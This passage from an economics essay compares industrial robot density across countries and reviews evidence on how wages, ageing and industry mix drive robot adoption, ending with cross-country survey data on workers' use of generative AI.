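| Japan | 452 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 469 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| United States | 323 | 1 | 1 |
| EU | 240 | 0.84 | 0.9 |

China's wage-adjusted density is about four times America's, close to the corrected result for 2021. With the old Chinese headcount and the same labor costs, the 2024 ratio would have been 11.7, so the change in headcount accounts for nearly all of the difference from ITIF's result. The Chinese figure is sensitive to labor cost and would be 5.3 at $5 an hour.

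In 2018 ITIF projected that China would overtake South Korea in wage-adjusted robot adoption by 2026 if both kept up their recent growth. With the corrected workforce figures, South Korea was still ahead in 2025.

ITIF attributes China's high robot density relative to its wages mainly to government subsidies. Subsidies may well have helped, but Japan's wage-adjusted density is nearly as high as China's and South Korea's is higher, so China is not the only country far above the United States on this measure. ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* presents it as a puzzle that high labor costs have not put the United States ahead of China in robot adoption. The United States is ahead per worker, so the puzzle is only why its lead is so small.

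### Does robot use rise in proportion to wages?

The wage adjustment makes sense only if a country with twice the labor cost should have about twice as many robots per worker. Germany and Japan don't fit this pattern well. At 2024 exchange rates, an hour of factory labor cost 2.76 times as much in Germany as in Japan, according to JILPT, but Germany's robot density in 2025 was only 4% higher.

Exchange rates also affect the results. Japan's wage-adjusted robot density was about 2.3 times America's in 2017, based on the Conference Board's labor costs for 2016, and 3.3 times by 2025. Over the same period, its actual density fell from 1.54 to 1.40 times the American figure. The adjusted ratio rose mostly because the yen fell, which lowered Japanese labor costs in dollars. Measured in yen, those costs fell by only about 3% between 2015 and 2024.

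Robots last for years, so density responds slowly to wages, and a sudden change in exchange rates is a hard test of whether wages predict density. But wages also predict density poorly for countries that have had high wages for a long time. Finland's labor cost in 2016 was within 1% of America's, according to the Conference Board. In 2025 Finland had 183 robots per 10,000 workers, according to Evertiq, which is a little over half the American density and lower than China's. Neighboring Sweden had 392. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranks Slovenia (315) and Taiwan (302) above Switzerland (294) for 2024, although Swiss wages are among the highest in the world.

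Adjusting for wages widens the gap in robot density among the six economies in the last table, which suggests that wage differences don't explain much of the variation in robot use. The highest density is 5.5 times the lowest before the adjustment and more than 6 times the lowest after it. In ITIF's larger sample for 2017, Russia still had only 12% of the robot density expected from its wages, while South Korea had 340%.

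The threshold model gives little reason to expect robot use to rise in proportion to wages, because every extra dollar of labor cost would have to push the same number of tasks over the threshold. The $250,000 system, running two shifts, crosses it at a labor cost of about $4.70 an hour, so the purchase pays at both Japan's $19 and Germany's $52. With ζ at 0, the system saves about 75% of the cost of the task in Japan and 91% in Germany. The payback period is much shorter in Germany, but Japanese firms already have a strong reason to buy.

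Wages decide whether a task is automated when a machine and a worker would cost about the same, as in a job with one worker on one shift. A country's robot density should therefore depend on how many such tasks it has, which varies with the kinds of factories it has and the volumes they produce. ITIF recognizes that industries matter, noting that carmakers account for 30% to 60% of robot adoption, depending on the country. It objects that several countries with large car industries, including the United States and Germany, still fell short of their expected densities. But those expected densities come from the proportional rule, which predicts very high densities for high-wage countries, so the shortfalls are weaker evidence than they seem.

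Many firms also see no task for a robot at any wage. In a 2023 survey by the US National Science Foundation, cited by ITIF, 55% of American manufacturing companies had no robots and considered them not applicable to their business. Another 21% did not know, 14% thought robots applicable but did not use them, and 8.3% had adopted them. ITIF takes the 55% as a sign of complacency, and some of these firms may be wrong about what current robots can do. But the survey counts a ten-person workshop the same as a car plant, and a workshop that makes small batches of different parts may be right that no available robot suits its work. Higher wages would do little to change its answer, but would matter more to the 14% that see a use for robots and have none.

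## Evidence that higher wages and ageing lead firms to buy robots

National wage levels predict robot density poorly, but a firm might still buy robots when its own wages go up. Comparing countries can't show whether this happens, partly because robots may also raise wages by making plants more productive. Economists therefore look for places where labor became more expensive or scarcer for reasons unrelated to robots. They have mostly used minimum-wage increases, which governments decide, and ageing, which depends largely on how many children people had decades earlier.

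### Firms on either side of a border

A province with booming factories can afford a higher minimum wage, and those factories might have bought robots anyway. The border design reduces this problem by comparing only neighboring places under different governments. Two cities on opposite sides of a provincial border have similar customers, suppliers and workers. If one province raises its minimum wage by more than the other, and more firms on that side then start buying robots, the minimum wage is the most likely reason.

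Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, applied this design to pairs of Chinese cities, using customs records to identify firms that imported robots. Between 2004 and 2007, minimum wages made almost no difference to robot adoption. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, more than half the average probability of 0.19%.

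The threshold model may explain why the effect appeared late. When labor is very cheap, a 10% raise still leaves it cheaper than a machine for nearly every task. If Chinese wages had moved closer to the cost of a robot by 2008, the same raise would have led more firms to buy one. The effect was also stronger for productive, private and coastal firms and for those in industries that use a lot of skilled labor, many of which were probably nearer the threshold. But the global financial crisis also fell in the second period, so wages may not fully explain the change.

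Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, studied robot imports from 2001 to 2012 and also found that rising minimum wages led firms to adopt robots. The effect was larger in big firms and in industries with a lot of routine work. Firms that bought robots went on to employ more people and pay them more. An earlier version, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers, far more than the four assumed in the payback calculation for a $250,000 system. At 15 workers costing $7 an hour each, that system would pay for itself in about 14 months instead of 60. The 15 is a statistical estimate of how much labor a robot's output is worth, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

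Newer American evidence covers a longer period. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked customs records to confidential census data for 1992 to 2021. Their sample had about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026). They counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased adoption by about 8% of its average level. The increase was 8.4% when they compared only firms in counties on opposite sides of a state border.

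The 8% increase is relative to the average, so if 1% of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, a 10% higher minimum wage would raise that to 1.08%, not 9%. The Chinese effect for 2008 to 2012 is about seven times as large, at 58% of the average. This may be partly because so few Chinese firms had robots then that a handful of extra buyers made a large proportional difference.

### Limits of the border design

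Neighboring provinces or states can differ in more than their minimum wages. If a province subsidizes robots in the same year that it raises the minimum wage, the estimated effect of the wage in a border comparison will include some of the subsidy's effect. Workers who commute to the better-paid side may force firms on the other side to raise pay too, which would make the measured effect too small. A firm could also move production to the cheaper side instead of buying a robot.

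Customs records miss robots that a firm buys from a domestic maker or through a local dealer. This mattered less in the Chinese studies, because foreign suppliers provided more than 80% of China's robots between 2001 and 2012. But domestic suppliers accounted for 55% of Chinese installations in 2025, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, so the same method would now miss most purchases.

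The American sample covers only firms with a single site, so it leaves out large carmakers, which are among the biggest buyers of robots. The results therefore apply best to small and medium-sized manufacturers.

The average American factory wage is far above any state's minimum, so raising the minimum by 10% increases a typical plant's payroll by much less than 10%. A general 10% rise in factory pay might therefore increase robot adoption by more than 8%, but the border studies can't show how much more.

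### Turkey's sudden increase

Turkey raised its national minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. Because the increase applied everywhere, Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024) could not compare firms on either side of a border. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, they compared firms that had many minimum-wage workers in 2015 with firms that had few. The increase suddenly made costs much higher for the first group and hardly affected the second. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any later divergence in their robot imports is due to the minimum wage.

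On average, they found no significant effect. Most Turkish manufacturers are small, and only 716 of 465,587 (about 0.15%) had ever imported a robot. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 13%. For medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees), each additional percentage point of minimum-wage workers increased the probability of importing robots by 0.4%. For large firms, the paper reports an increase of 2.7% in one place and 2% in another. The response was also stronger in more competitive industries.

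Minimum-wage workers made up 4.8% of staff at Turkish firms that import robots, compared with more than 40% of employees in the data as a whole. A higher minimum wage therefore mainly affects small firms that rarely buy robots, so even a very large increase can have little effect on the number of robots in a country.

Lichtenberg reports that after Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many people doing simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* found that larger plants, exporters and plants with more low-skilled labor were more likely to adopt robots.

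### Ageing and the supply of factory workers

Ageing can raise labor costs without any change in the law. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that it makes production workers scarce. In American data, the share of people in blue-collar jobs drops sharply after about age 50 to 55, and robots do the kind of work that younger and middle-aged people do. When there are fewer of these people relative to older ones, their wages rise and robots become a better buy. National averages can hide this, because average labor costs may hardly change while production workers become more expensive.

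They tested the idea on 60 countries. Their measure of ageing is the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included the years after 2014, when their robot data end, because a robot lasts about 12 years and a firm buying one has to think about who will be available to hire. Their main equation, in simplified form, is:

yearly increase in robots per 1,000 workers = β × ageing + other factors

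β (beta) is the effect of ageing, and the other factors include income, schooling, population and region. The number of workers is each country's industrial workforce in 1990, from the International Labour Organization. It doesn't change when a country later loses factory jobs, and the IFR's mistaken count of Chinese workers doesn't affect it.

A simple comparison of countries could mislead here too, because people move to places with plenty of jobs, so a country's age structure may partly result from how its industries are doing. Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates between 1950 and 1985 as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect robot purchases only by changing the age of the population. For example, birth rates in 1960 helped determine how many 50-year-olds a country had in 2010, but robots did not influence parents' decisions in 1960.

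The estimate of β was 0.73 without the instrument and 0.78 with it. A 10-percentage-point increase in ageing meant about 0.08 more robots per 1,000 workers each year, or 1.6 more over the 21 years from 1993 to 2014, when the average country added about 3 per 1,000 workers. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

The ratio of older to middle-aged people was expected to rise by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if America had been ageing like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large. MIT News' *Study*, a press summary from Acemoglu's university, gives 80% instead of half, based on a version of the estimate that weights countries with large manufacturing sectors more heavily.

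Several checks support the view that ageing leads firms to adopt robots. Current and expected ageing predicted robot adoption after 1993, but ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not. The pattern also held within industries, so it isn't simply that countries with older populations make more cars. A 10-point increase in ageing was associated with 0.25 more robot installations a year per 1,000 workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, but only 0.05 more in textiles, which do not. Ageing countries also imported more numerically controlled machine tools and automatic welding machines, but not more computers. If they were adopting more new technology in general, they would probably have imported more computers too.

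The study left Japan out of its main sample because the IFR had changed how it counted Japanese robots, so the 35% figure excludes the best-known example of an ageing country with many robots. South Korea was both the fastest-ageing country in the sample and the one adopting the most robots. The result held in tests designed to limit South Korea's influence, although some of those estimates were smaller.

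The comparison within the United States depends more on the instrument, which is birth rates. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots by area, so they looked at whether each of 722 local labor markets had a robot integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. With the instrument, ten points more ageing made an integrator 6.5 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 20%. Without it, the figure was about 1.5 points. The larger estimate is probably better because migration between American regions is common, but it is valid only if birth rates affect local industry solely through the age of the population.

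### Labor shortages

Some studies measure labor scarcity more directly, using firms that have trouble hiring or regions that suddenly gain workers. Benmelech and Zator (2022), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found that firms invest in robots when they struggle to find workers, and employ more people afterwards. Total employment still fell slightly in the industries and regions most exposed to robots, so growth at the adopting firms did not make up for losses at other firms.

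About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to West Germany after the collapse of the Soviet Union, many of them willing to take low-skilled manual jobs. Most West German states began assigning them to regions in 1996 and 1997, so they could not choose the places with the best jobs. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer and colleagues, 2024) compares regions before and after they received these workers. Regions that gained more low-skilled workers produced fewer automation patents, and the drop was largest among big manufacturers. This is evidence about inventing machines rather than buying them, but it is consistent with the ageing result, since plentiful labor reduced the incentive to replace it.

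*The Employment Consequences of Robots*, a draft study of individual firms, concluded that firms adopted robots to improve the quality of their products and services, not to reduce labor costs. Consistent welds, for example, are valuable whatever a welder earns. This finding doesn't contradict the minimum-wage studies, which measure how many additional firms buy a robot when wages go up. Most buyers could be seeking better quality while a few buy robots because wages have risen.

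### Japan and South Korea in recent years

The ageing study's robot data end in 2014, and later data look less favorable to the theory. Japan keeps ageing, yet its robot installations fell by 19% in 2025. South Korea's installations have been flat at about 31,000 a year since 2019. In the United States, which was ageing more slowly than the average rich country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, installations rose by 12% in 2025.

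A single year is a poor test of a theory about two decades, but robot density allows a longer comparison of Japan and the United States. From 2017 to 2025, it rose from 308 to 452 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in Japan and from about 200 to 323 in the United States, so Japan's increase was larger by about 21. If Japan were ageing faster than the United States by the same margin as Germany, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate would predict a difference of about 12 over eight years. The observed difference matches that prediction in direction and rough size, though a closer comparison isn't possible because their workforce measure is broader than the IFR's. In percentage terms, however, American density grew faster.

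South Korea's flat installations are also compatible with the theory that ageing leads firms to buy robots, because the country's stock of robots can still grow. If 4% to 7% of its roughly 392,000 robots retire each year, it needs 16,000 to 27,000 new ones to replace them, so installing 31,000 adds 4,000 to 15,000 a year. But the theory does not easily explain why installations are not rising, since a shrinking supply of young workers should make robots more attractive each year.

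IFR nevertheless expects demographic change to support demand for robots worldwide. Xinhua reports that IFR expects the same in China, with average growth of 5% to 10% a year through 2029. But China's recent growth has been too uneven for demography to explain it. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, while the age of the population changed far less.

### What wages and ageing leave unexplained

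Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries and half of the gap between Germany and the United States. If the same proportion held for the 2025 robot densities, the United States with Germany's ageing would have about 396 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers instead of 323, compared with 469 in Germany. Higher German labor costs may account for some of the remaining gap.

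The gap between South Korea and Germany is harder to explain. Both countries were ageing quickly, and by Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, South Korea had 19.7 robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 2014 and Germany had 17.1. By the IFR's measure, South Korea had more than twice Germany's density in 2025, though its labor cost about half as much. Some of the difference between the two comparisons arises because Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for South Korea's long working hours and include construction workers. But South Korea's lower wages should have slowed its adoption of robots, and ageing would need to have an extremely large effect to outweigh them.

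Much of the growth in robot use has also been outside the countries with the highest wages. ITIF's *Developing Countries Are Leading Global Growth in Robot Adoption* (2022), a commentary on Benmelech and Zator's work, reports that adoption grew by about 70% in North America and Europe between 2000 and 2016 and by more than 300% in the rest of the world. The rest of the world includes rich countries such as Japan and South Korea, but Benmelech and Zator attribute most of the recent growth to developing countries catching up.

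Estimates of how wages affect robot adoption differ too much to show how much rising pay contributed in China. Pay in China's larger factories more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, or roughly 40% every five years. A 40% rise would increase adoption by about 32% using the American estimate and about 230% using Fan and colleagues' estimate. China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, so on these figures wages could explain less than a quarter of the increase or all of it. The calculation also applies both estimates to a wage rise well beyond the changes they were based on. Both estimates concern firms buying their first robot, while density also rises when existing users buy more.

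Wages and ageing also change too slowly to explain the timing of purchases. The IFR thinks an upturn is possible in South Korea, but that depends on when carmakers' new investments take effect. A carmaker that builds a new plant or changes models may order thousands of robots at once, and a country without large car plants will get few such orders even if its labor is expensive.

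## Which industries hold the robots

About a third of the world's industrial robots work in the car industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *One Million Robots Work in Car Industry Worldwide*. Electronics makers and the metal and machinery industry are the other big buyers. A country's robot density therefore depends partly on what its factories make.

The table shows who bought new robots in three of the five economies. The Chinese figures come from Xinhua. The American and Japanese figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) and *Japan's Car Industry Has Highest Robot Installations in Five Years* (2025), respectively.

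| Economy | Electronics | Cars | Metal and machinery | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 96,400 (27%) | 78,900 (22%) | 78,700 (22%) | about 100,000 (28%) |
| United States, 2024 | 2,800 (8%) | 13,600 (40%) | 3,500 (10%) | about 14,300 (42%) |
| Japan, 2024 | about 14,000 (31%) | about 13,000 (29%) | included in the next column | about 17,500 (39%) |

China's growth in robot installations in 2025 came entirely from the three traditional customers. Installations rose by 16% in electronics, 38% in cars and 44% in metal and machinery. Together, these industries installed about 59,000 more robots than in 2024. The whole market grew by the same number, so installations by all other customers stayed flat at about 100,000.

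Some industries differed widely from that average. Popa reports that installations in China's food and beverage industry fell by 37% after rising by 86% the year before, leaving them about 17% above their 2023 level. Textile installations fell by 92%. A drop that steep suggests that a few large orders had inflated the 2024 figure, or that suppliers had assigned some robots to the wrong industry.

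The International Federation of Robotics credits Chinese manufacturers with leading the spread of robots into new industries. They lead in number, but buyers outside the three big industries took a larger share of new robots in the United States than in China. This comparison is rough because the US figure may include robots that suppliers did not assign to any industry.

### Why car and electronics plants suit robots

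A conventional robot pays for itself when its programmed path stays useful for years and the machine rarely stands idle. Car plants meet both conditions because each body needs thousands of welds in fixed places, the same model runs for several years, and the line often works two or three shifts. The parts are also heavy, so robots replace work that is slow and tiring for people. In electronics the parts are tiny, and robots are useful because they can place them precisely many thousands of times a day.

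Clothing lacks these conditions. Cloth stretches and folds, so no two pieces lie in quite the same way. In *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs*, De Vries, Gentile and colleagues (2020) contrast sewing, which takes dexterity that is hard to program, with car assembly, where robots have reduced errors. They define an industry's technical feasibility as the share of its tasks that robots could do. The limit is not absolute, since they also mention an Adidas factory that automated nearly everything.

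As in the threshold model, higher wages make no difference to tasks that no robot can do. De Vries and colleagues expect this limit to matter most in rich countries, where labor is already expensive enough to justify using robots for most of the tasks they can do.

### Robot density inside and outside car plants

If wages determine how quickly companies in the same industry adopt robots, carmakers in high-wage countries should have the most robots per worker. Japanese car plants had 1,531 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *Europe's Auto Industry Installed 23,000 New Robots* (2025) puts the German figure at 1,492. American plants had 1,457 in 2021 and, judging by their place in the 2023 ranking, between 1,412 and 1,531 in 2023.

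These three countries are within about 5% of each other, although an hour of factory labor costs about $19 in Japan, $44 in the United States and $52 in Germany. Carmakers pay more than the average manufacturer, so the wage gap in carmaking may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear. The result fits the threshold model, since labor in all three countries costs far more than a busy robot.

South Korea's car plants had 2,867 robots per 10,000 workers in 2021, nearly twice as many as those in Germany or the United States, even though its labor is cheaper. Some of this gap might come from differences in which suppliers and contract workers the statistics include. Switzerland ranks first with 3,876 despite having no major carmaker, which shows that a small workforce can produce a very high density.

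American manufacturers outside the car industry had an estimated 190 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023. The IFR sells the actual figures in a paid report. The estimate assumes that carmakers hold 40% of the country's robots, the same as their share of new robots bought in 2024. They would then account for 118 of the 295 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Dividing 118 by the car industry's density of 1,457 gives its share of manufacturing workers, about 8%. The remaining 177 robots are spread over the other 92% of workers.

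| Economy | National density, 2023 | Density in car plants | Car industry's share of manufacturing workers (estimate) | Density in other factories (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 2,867 (2021) | 12% (illustrative) | 759 |
| Japan | 419 | 1,531 (2023) | 7% | 335 |
| Germany | 429 | 1,492 (2023) | 10% (illustrative) | 311 |
| United States | 295 | 1,457 (2021) | 8% | 194 |
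| China | 193 (2025) | no comparable figure | no estimate | 150 to 170 (2025) |

The estimate for Japan assumes that carmakers hold 25% of the robots, their usual share of purchases. The estimates for Germany and South Korea assume one third, based on carmakers' share in Europe for Germany and their share worldwide for South Korea. The range for China holds if carmakers have 22% of the robots, their share of 2025 purchases, and employ no more than a tenth of factory workers.

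The table uses 2023 data because South Korea's 2024 figure is doubtful. It is 21% higher than the 1,012 the IFR reported for 2023, but the robots installed in 2024 came to less than 8% of the stock.

### Splitting a gap into mix and intensity

A country's robot density is the average of its industries' densities, weighted by how many people each industry employs:

D = s₁ × d₁ + s₂ × d₂ + …

Here D is the national density, s is an industry's share of manufacturing workers and d is its own density. Two countries can differ because their workers are in different industries (the industry mix) or because the same industry uses more robots per worker in one of them (the intensity). The gap between South Korea (K) and the United States (U) splits exactly into these two parts, with Σ meaning the sum over all industries:

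D(K) − D(U) = Σ [s(K) − s(U)] × d(U) + Σ s(K) × [d(K) − d(U)]

If the United States had South Korea's shares of workers in each industry but kept its own number of robots per worker in each, it would have about 346 robots per 10,000 workers instead of 295. This calculation puts 12% of workers in car plants, with 1,457 robots per 10,000 workers, and 88% elsewhere, with 194. Industry mix therefore accounts for 51 of the 717 robots per 10,000 workers that separate the countries, or 7%. Differences in robots per worker within industries account for the other 666.

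The share of the gap that industry mix explains depends on which country's robot densities the calculation uses. If South Korea kept its own densities but had America's smaller share of car workers, its overall figure would fall from 1,012 to 928, and mix would explain 12% of the gap. The assumed share of Korean manufacturing workers who make cars matters little to the conclusion. Even if it were a fifth, the country's other factories would have about 548 robots per 10,000 workers, almost three times the figure for American factories outside the car industry.

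But "other factories" is a broad category that includes South Korea's large electronics industry, which the IFR names alongside cars as the source of the country's lead. A calculation with only two groups counts the effect of that industry's size as intensity rather than mix. Suppose electronics employs 20% of Korean manufacturing workers, at a density of 2,000, and 10% of American ones. If South Korea had America's shares of workers in all three groups, its density would fall to about 752, and mix would explain 36% of the gap. Finer categories might raise that further. Most of the gap would still come from Korean plants using more robots than American plants in the same broad industry.

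Germany's lead over the United States was much smaller, at 134 robots per 10,000 workers. Industry mix explains about 19% of that lead if the German car industry employs 10% of the country's manufacturing workers, and about 38% if it employs 12%. Ageing could account for much of the rest, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that it affects robot adoption within industries as well as between countries.

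Industry mix matters more for countries with few car plants. In 2023, Finnish car plants had 1,288 robots per 10,000 workers, only 14% fewer than German ones. But Finland's national density in 2025 was 183, compared with Germany's 469. Finland's car industry is too small to lift the national average.

### ITIF's objection

The estimates above support part of ITIF's objection that the United States and Germany fell short of their expected robot densities despite their large car industries. The United States makes more cars than any country except China, but car workers are about 8% of its manufacturing workforce. Raising that share to South Korea's 12% would add only about 50 robots per 10,000 workers.

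Mexico is an even clearer example of a country with a strong car industry whose other factories use few robots. Carmakers bought 63% of its new robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, yet Interempresas puts the country's density at 64 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. If carmakers also have 63% of all installed robots and employ up to a fifth of manufacturing workers, Mexico's other factories have no more than about 30 robots per 10,000 workers.

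ITIF's benchmark is much less accurate within the car industry. It assumes that robot use should rise in proportion to pay, so based on average factory labor costs, German car plants should have about 2.8 times as many robots per worker as Japanese ones, but they have 3% fewer. American car plants do not meaningfully lag German or Japanese ones, so the American shortfall is almost entirely in other factories.

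Japan's electronics industry bought five times as many robots as America's in 2024, even though Japan has fewer manufacturing workers. American firms could be slow to automate, or they could be making products that suit robots less well. Industry totals can't separate these explanations, because a plant that assembles phones and one that makes military radar both count as electronics.

### A small part of investment

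Outside a few industries, firms spend very little on robots. Benmelech and Zator combined the federation's robot counts with investment data for nine rich countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Italy. Assuming an average price of €45,000 per robot, they estimated that robots made up 0.2% to 0.3% of spending on equipment and less than 0.1% of all capital investment.

Besides the robot arm, a buyer needs grippers, safety fencing, programming and installation. Benmelech and Zator cite a federation estimate that the full system can cost three times as much as the robot. To check this, they used the accounts of almost 55,000 large European manufacturers to measure how much more firms invested where robot deliveries were higher. Robot-related spending was about 2% of capital spending in manufacturing as a whole and about 15% in the car industry.

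Their figures also show that the number of robots per worker more than doubled between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, but carmakers remained by far the heaviest users and light industries such as food and textiles still had few. Computers took a smaller share of investment in 1980 than robots did in 1995, but spending on computers rose sharply within a decade, while spending on robots did not.

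In the same data, Germany and Italy devoted the largest share of investment to robots, which Benmelech and Zator attribute to their car and heavy industries. Within the car industry alone, the countries ranked quite differently. They conclude that industry structure strongly influences national totals. This seems to conflict with the small role of industry mix in South Korea's lead, partly because their sample leaves out South Korea, Japan and China. Among Western countries with broadly similar factories, industry mix can explain more of the gaps.

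The data end in 2016, and installations worldwide have since doubled. At the same price and threefold multiple, the 93 robots South Korea installed per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025 would cost about €1,260 per worker, and the 30 installed in the United States about €400. By comparison, firms across all industries in the older data spent €1,722 per worker each year on software and databases. Robots are probably a modest expense for the average manufacturer, even in South Korea, the most automated country.

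Robots may be more common outside factories than the federation's counts suggest. *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 workplaces, estimated that about a quarter of Germany's robots were outside manufacturing in 2018. Most of the non-manufacturing workplaces that used robots had only one. If the estimate is right, dividing all of a country's robots by its manufacturing workers overstates how automated its factories are.

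### Large plants, suppliers and installers

Within each industry, a few plants own most of the robots. Only 8.2% of German manufacturing plants used any in 2018, and even in the car industry only 24% did. The top 5% of robot-using plants had half of all the robots. The median manufacturer with robots had two, while the top tenth averaged 40.

Plant size does not fully explain this, because the heaviest users also had the most robots per worker. The pattern appeared in almost every industry, not only in car making. Plants with robots employed about 30% of Germany's manufacturing workers, so robot density in those plants was more than three times the national figure.

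Setup costs help explain why large plants dominate robot use. For example, a €45,000 robot might cost €135,000 as a full system, including €40,000 for designing and testing the workstation. A plant that buys ten identical systems pays that €40,000 only once, so the average cost falls to €99,000 per system.

Carmakers' orders also give some of their suppliers enough volume to justify robots. A firm with a contract to make one bracket for several years is an example. Among suppliers, robots are most common in the first tier, which sells directly to carmakers, according to Automation.com's *New Record* (2023). Second-tier suppliers, which sell to the first tier, are catching up as robots become easier to program. A country with many car suppliers may therefore have many robots in plants that the statistics classify as metal or plastics firms. In Germany, plastics plants were slightly more likely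 than car plants to have a robot.

Smaller firms usually depend on an integrator to design and install a robot system, but only about a fifth of the American local labor markets that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied had one. Elsewhere, a workshop would have to bring in engineers from farther away to install and repair its robots. Integrators tend to open where large customers already are, so their location is partly a result of robot use, but small firms nearby can then hire them too.

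The IFR expects easier programming and integration to reduce these costs and bring in new kinds of customers. It reports that carmakers are still the largest robot users in Germany but that their share is shrinking. Robots may be spreading to other industries, but German installations fell by 8% in 2025, so the share could also have shrunk because carmakers cut their orders more than other firms.

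## Who uses AI software at work, and why

Large plants own most industrial robots because a robot needs steady volume, an installer and several years of work. AI software needs little more than a computer and a subscription, and it has reached far more workers. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of American workers used generative AI (software that creates text, images or code on request) for their jobs in early 2026, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries.

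Countries also rank differently in AI use than in robot use. Germany has about 45% more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, but a smaller share of its workers use AI. Japan also has more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, but has lower AI use by every available measure. South Korea has the most robots per manufacturing worker, but is about level with the United States in AI use at work.

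### What a subscription costs beside an hour of work

Wages affect the adoption of AI software less than the adoption of robots because the software is so cheap. ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus value-added tax in Europe, according to Bick and colleagues. That is the cost of 27 minutes of factory labor in the United States and 25 minutes in Germany. A $20 subscription would cost as much as about 48 minutes of factory labor in South Korea and a little over an hour in Japan. An hour a day of a Japanese factory worker's time costs about $400 a month, so the subscription would pay for itself by saving three minutes a day.

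Users report saving much more than that. Across the seven countries in the study, workers who had used AI in the previous week estimated that it saved them 1.92 hours, or about 8.3 hours a month. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself wherever an hour of work costs more than $2.40. Even Chinese factory labor, at under $7 an hour, very likely costs more than that.

This calculation leaves out the time people spend learning the software, checking for its mistakes and rearranging their work around it. It also assumes that the employer benefits from the hours saved. More expensive tools could make wages matter again. A tool that cost $200 a month and saved the same 8.3 hours would break even at a labor cost of $24 an hour, more than a Japanese factory worker costs and about what a Korean one does. In practice, a tool at that price would have to save more time to find buyers.

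Some small firms see cost as a barrier. Asia Economy's *Only 1 in 10 Small Businesses in Seoul Use AI* reports a survey of 300 small businesses in which 9.7% used AI and the owners named cost as the biggest difficulty. Basic chatbots are free, so the owners may have been thinking of specialized systems or their own time. AI would also save little time for a restaurant owner who has an hour of paperwork a week.

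### One question in seven countries

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, using translations of the same questionnaire. They surveyed about 5,000 workers per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. They recruited respondents through a commercial online panel and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. People who join online panels may like technology more than others do, but the American estimates of ChatGPT use agree closely with those from a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses.

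British workers came closest to the American rate, at 36%, and Italian workers were furthest from it, at 26%. The gap in working time spent using AI is wider, because Americans who use AI also use it more intensively. Americans spent 5.2% of their total working time on it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

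The gap grew between the two rounds. The American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. With about 3,000 respondents per country in the second round, a change of a point or less could be due to chance. The surveys probably undercount use everywhere, because some people don't notice the AI built into a search engine or an office program.

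### What firms report

Statistical agencies have asked firms about AI in different ways, so their results are harder to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed 157,000 firms with at least ten employees in early 2025. The US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size and publishes new results every two weeks. Bick and colleagues brought together results from both surveys, and the table shows their figures with the question wording behind each one.

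| Survey | Who answered | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | Employed adults | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | US 43%, six European countries 32% |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | Firms with 10 or more employees | "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" (eight listed) | EU 20% |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | The same firms | Follow-up on whether they use AI in production or service processes | EU 4% |
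| Census Bureau, early 2025 | Employers of every size | Whether the business used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks | US 7% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | Employers of every size | The same, but for "any of its business functions" | US 17% |

Production is the only use that both agencies asked about at the same time, and American firms lead in it, 7% to 4%. Only Sweden, at 9%, and Austria had higher rates than the United States. The American figure may be too low by comparison, because it includes firms with fewer than ten employees and covers only two weeks.

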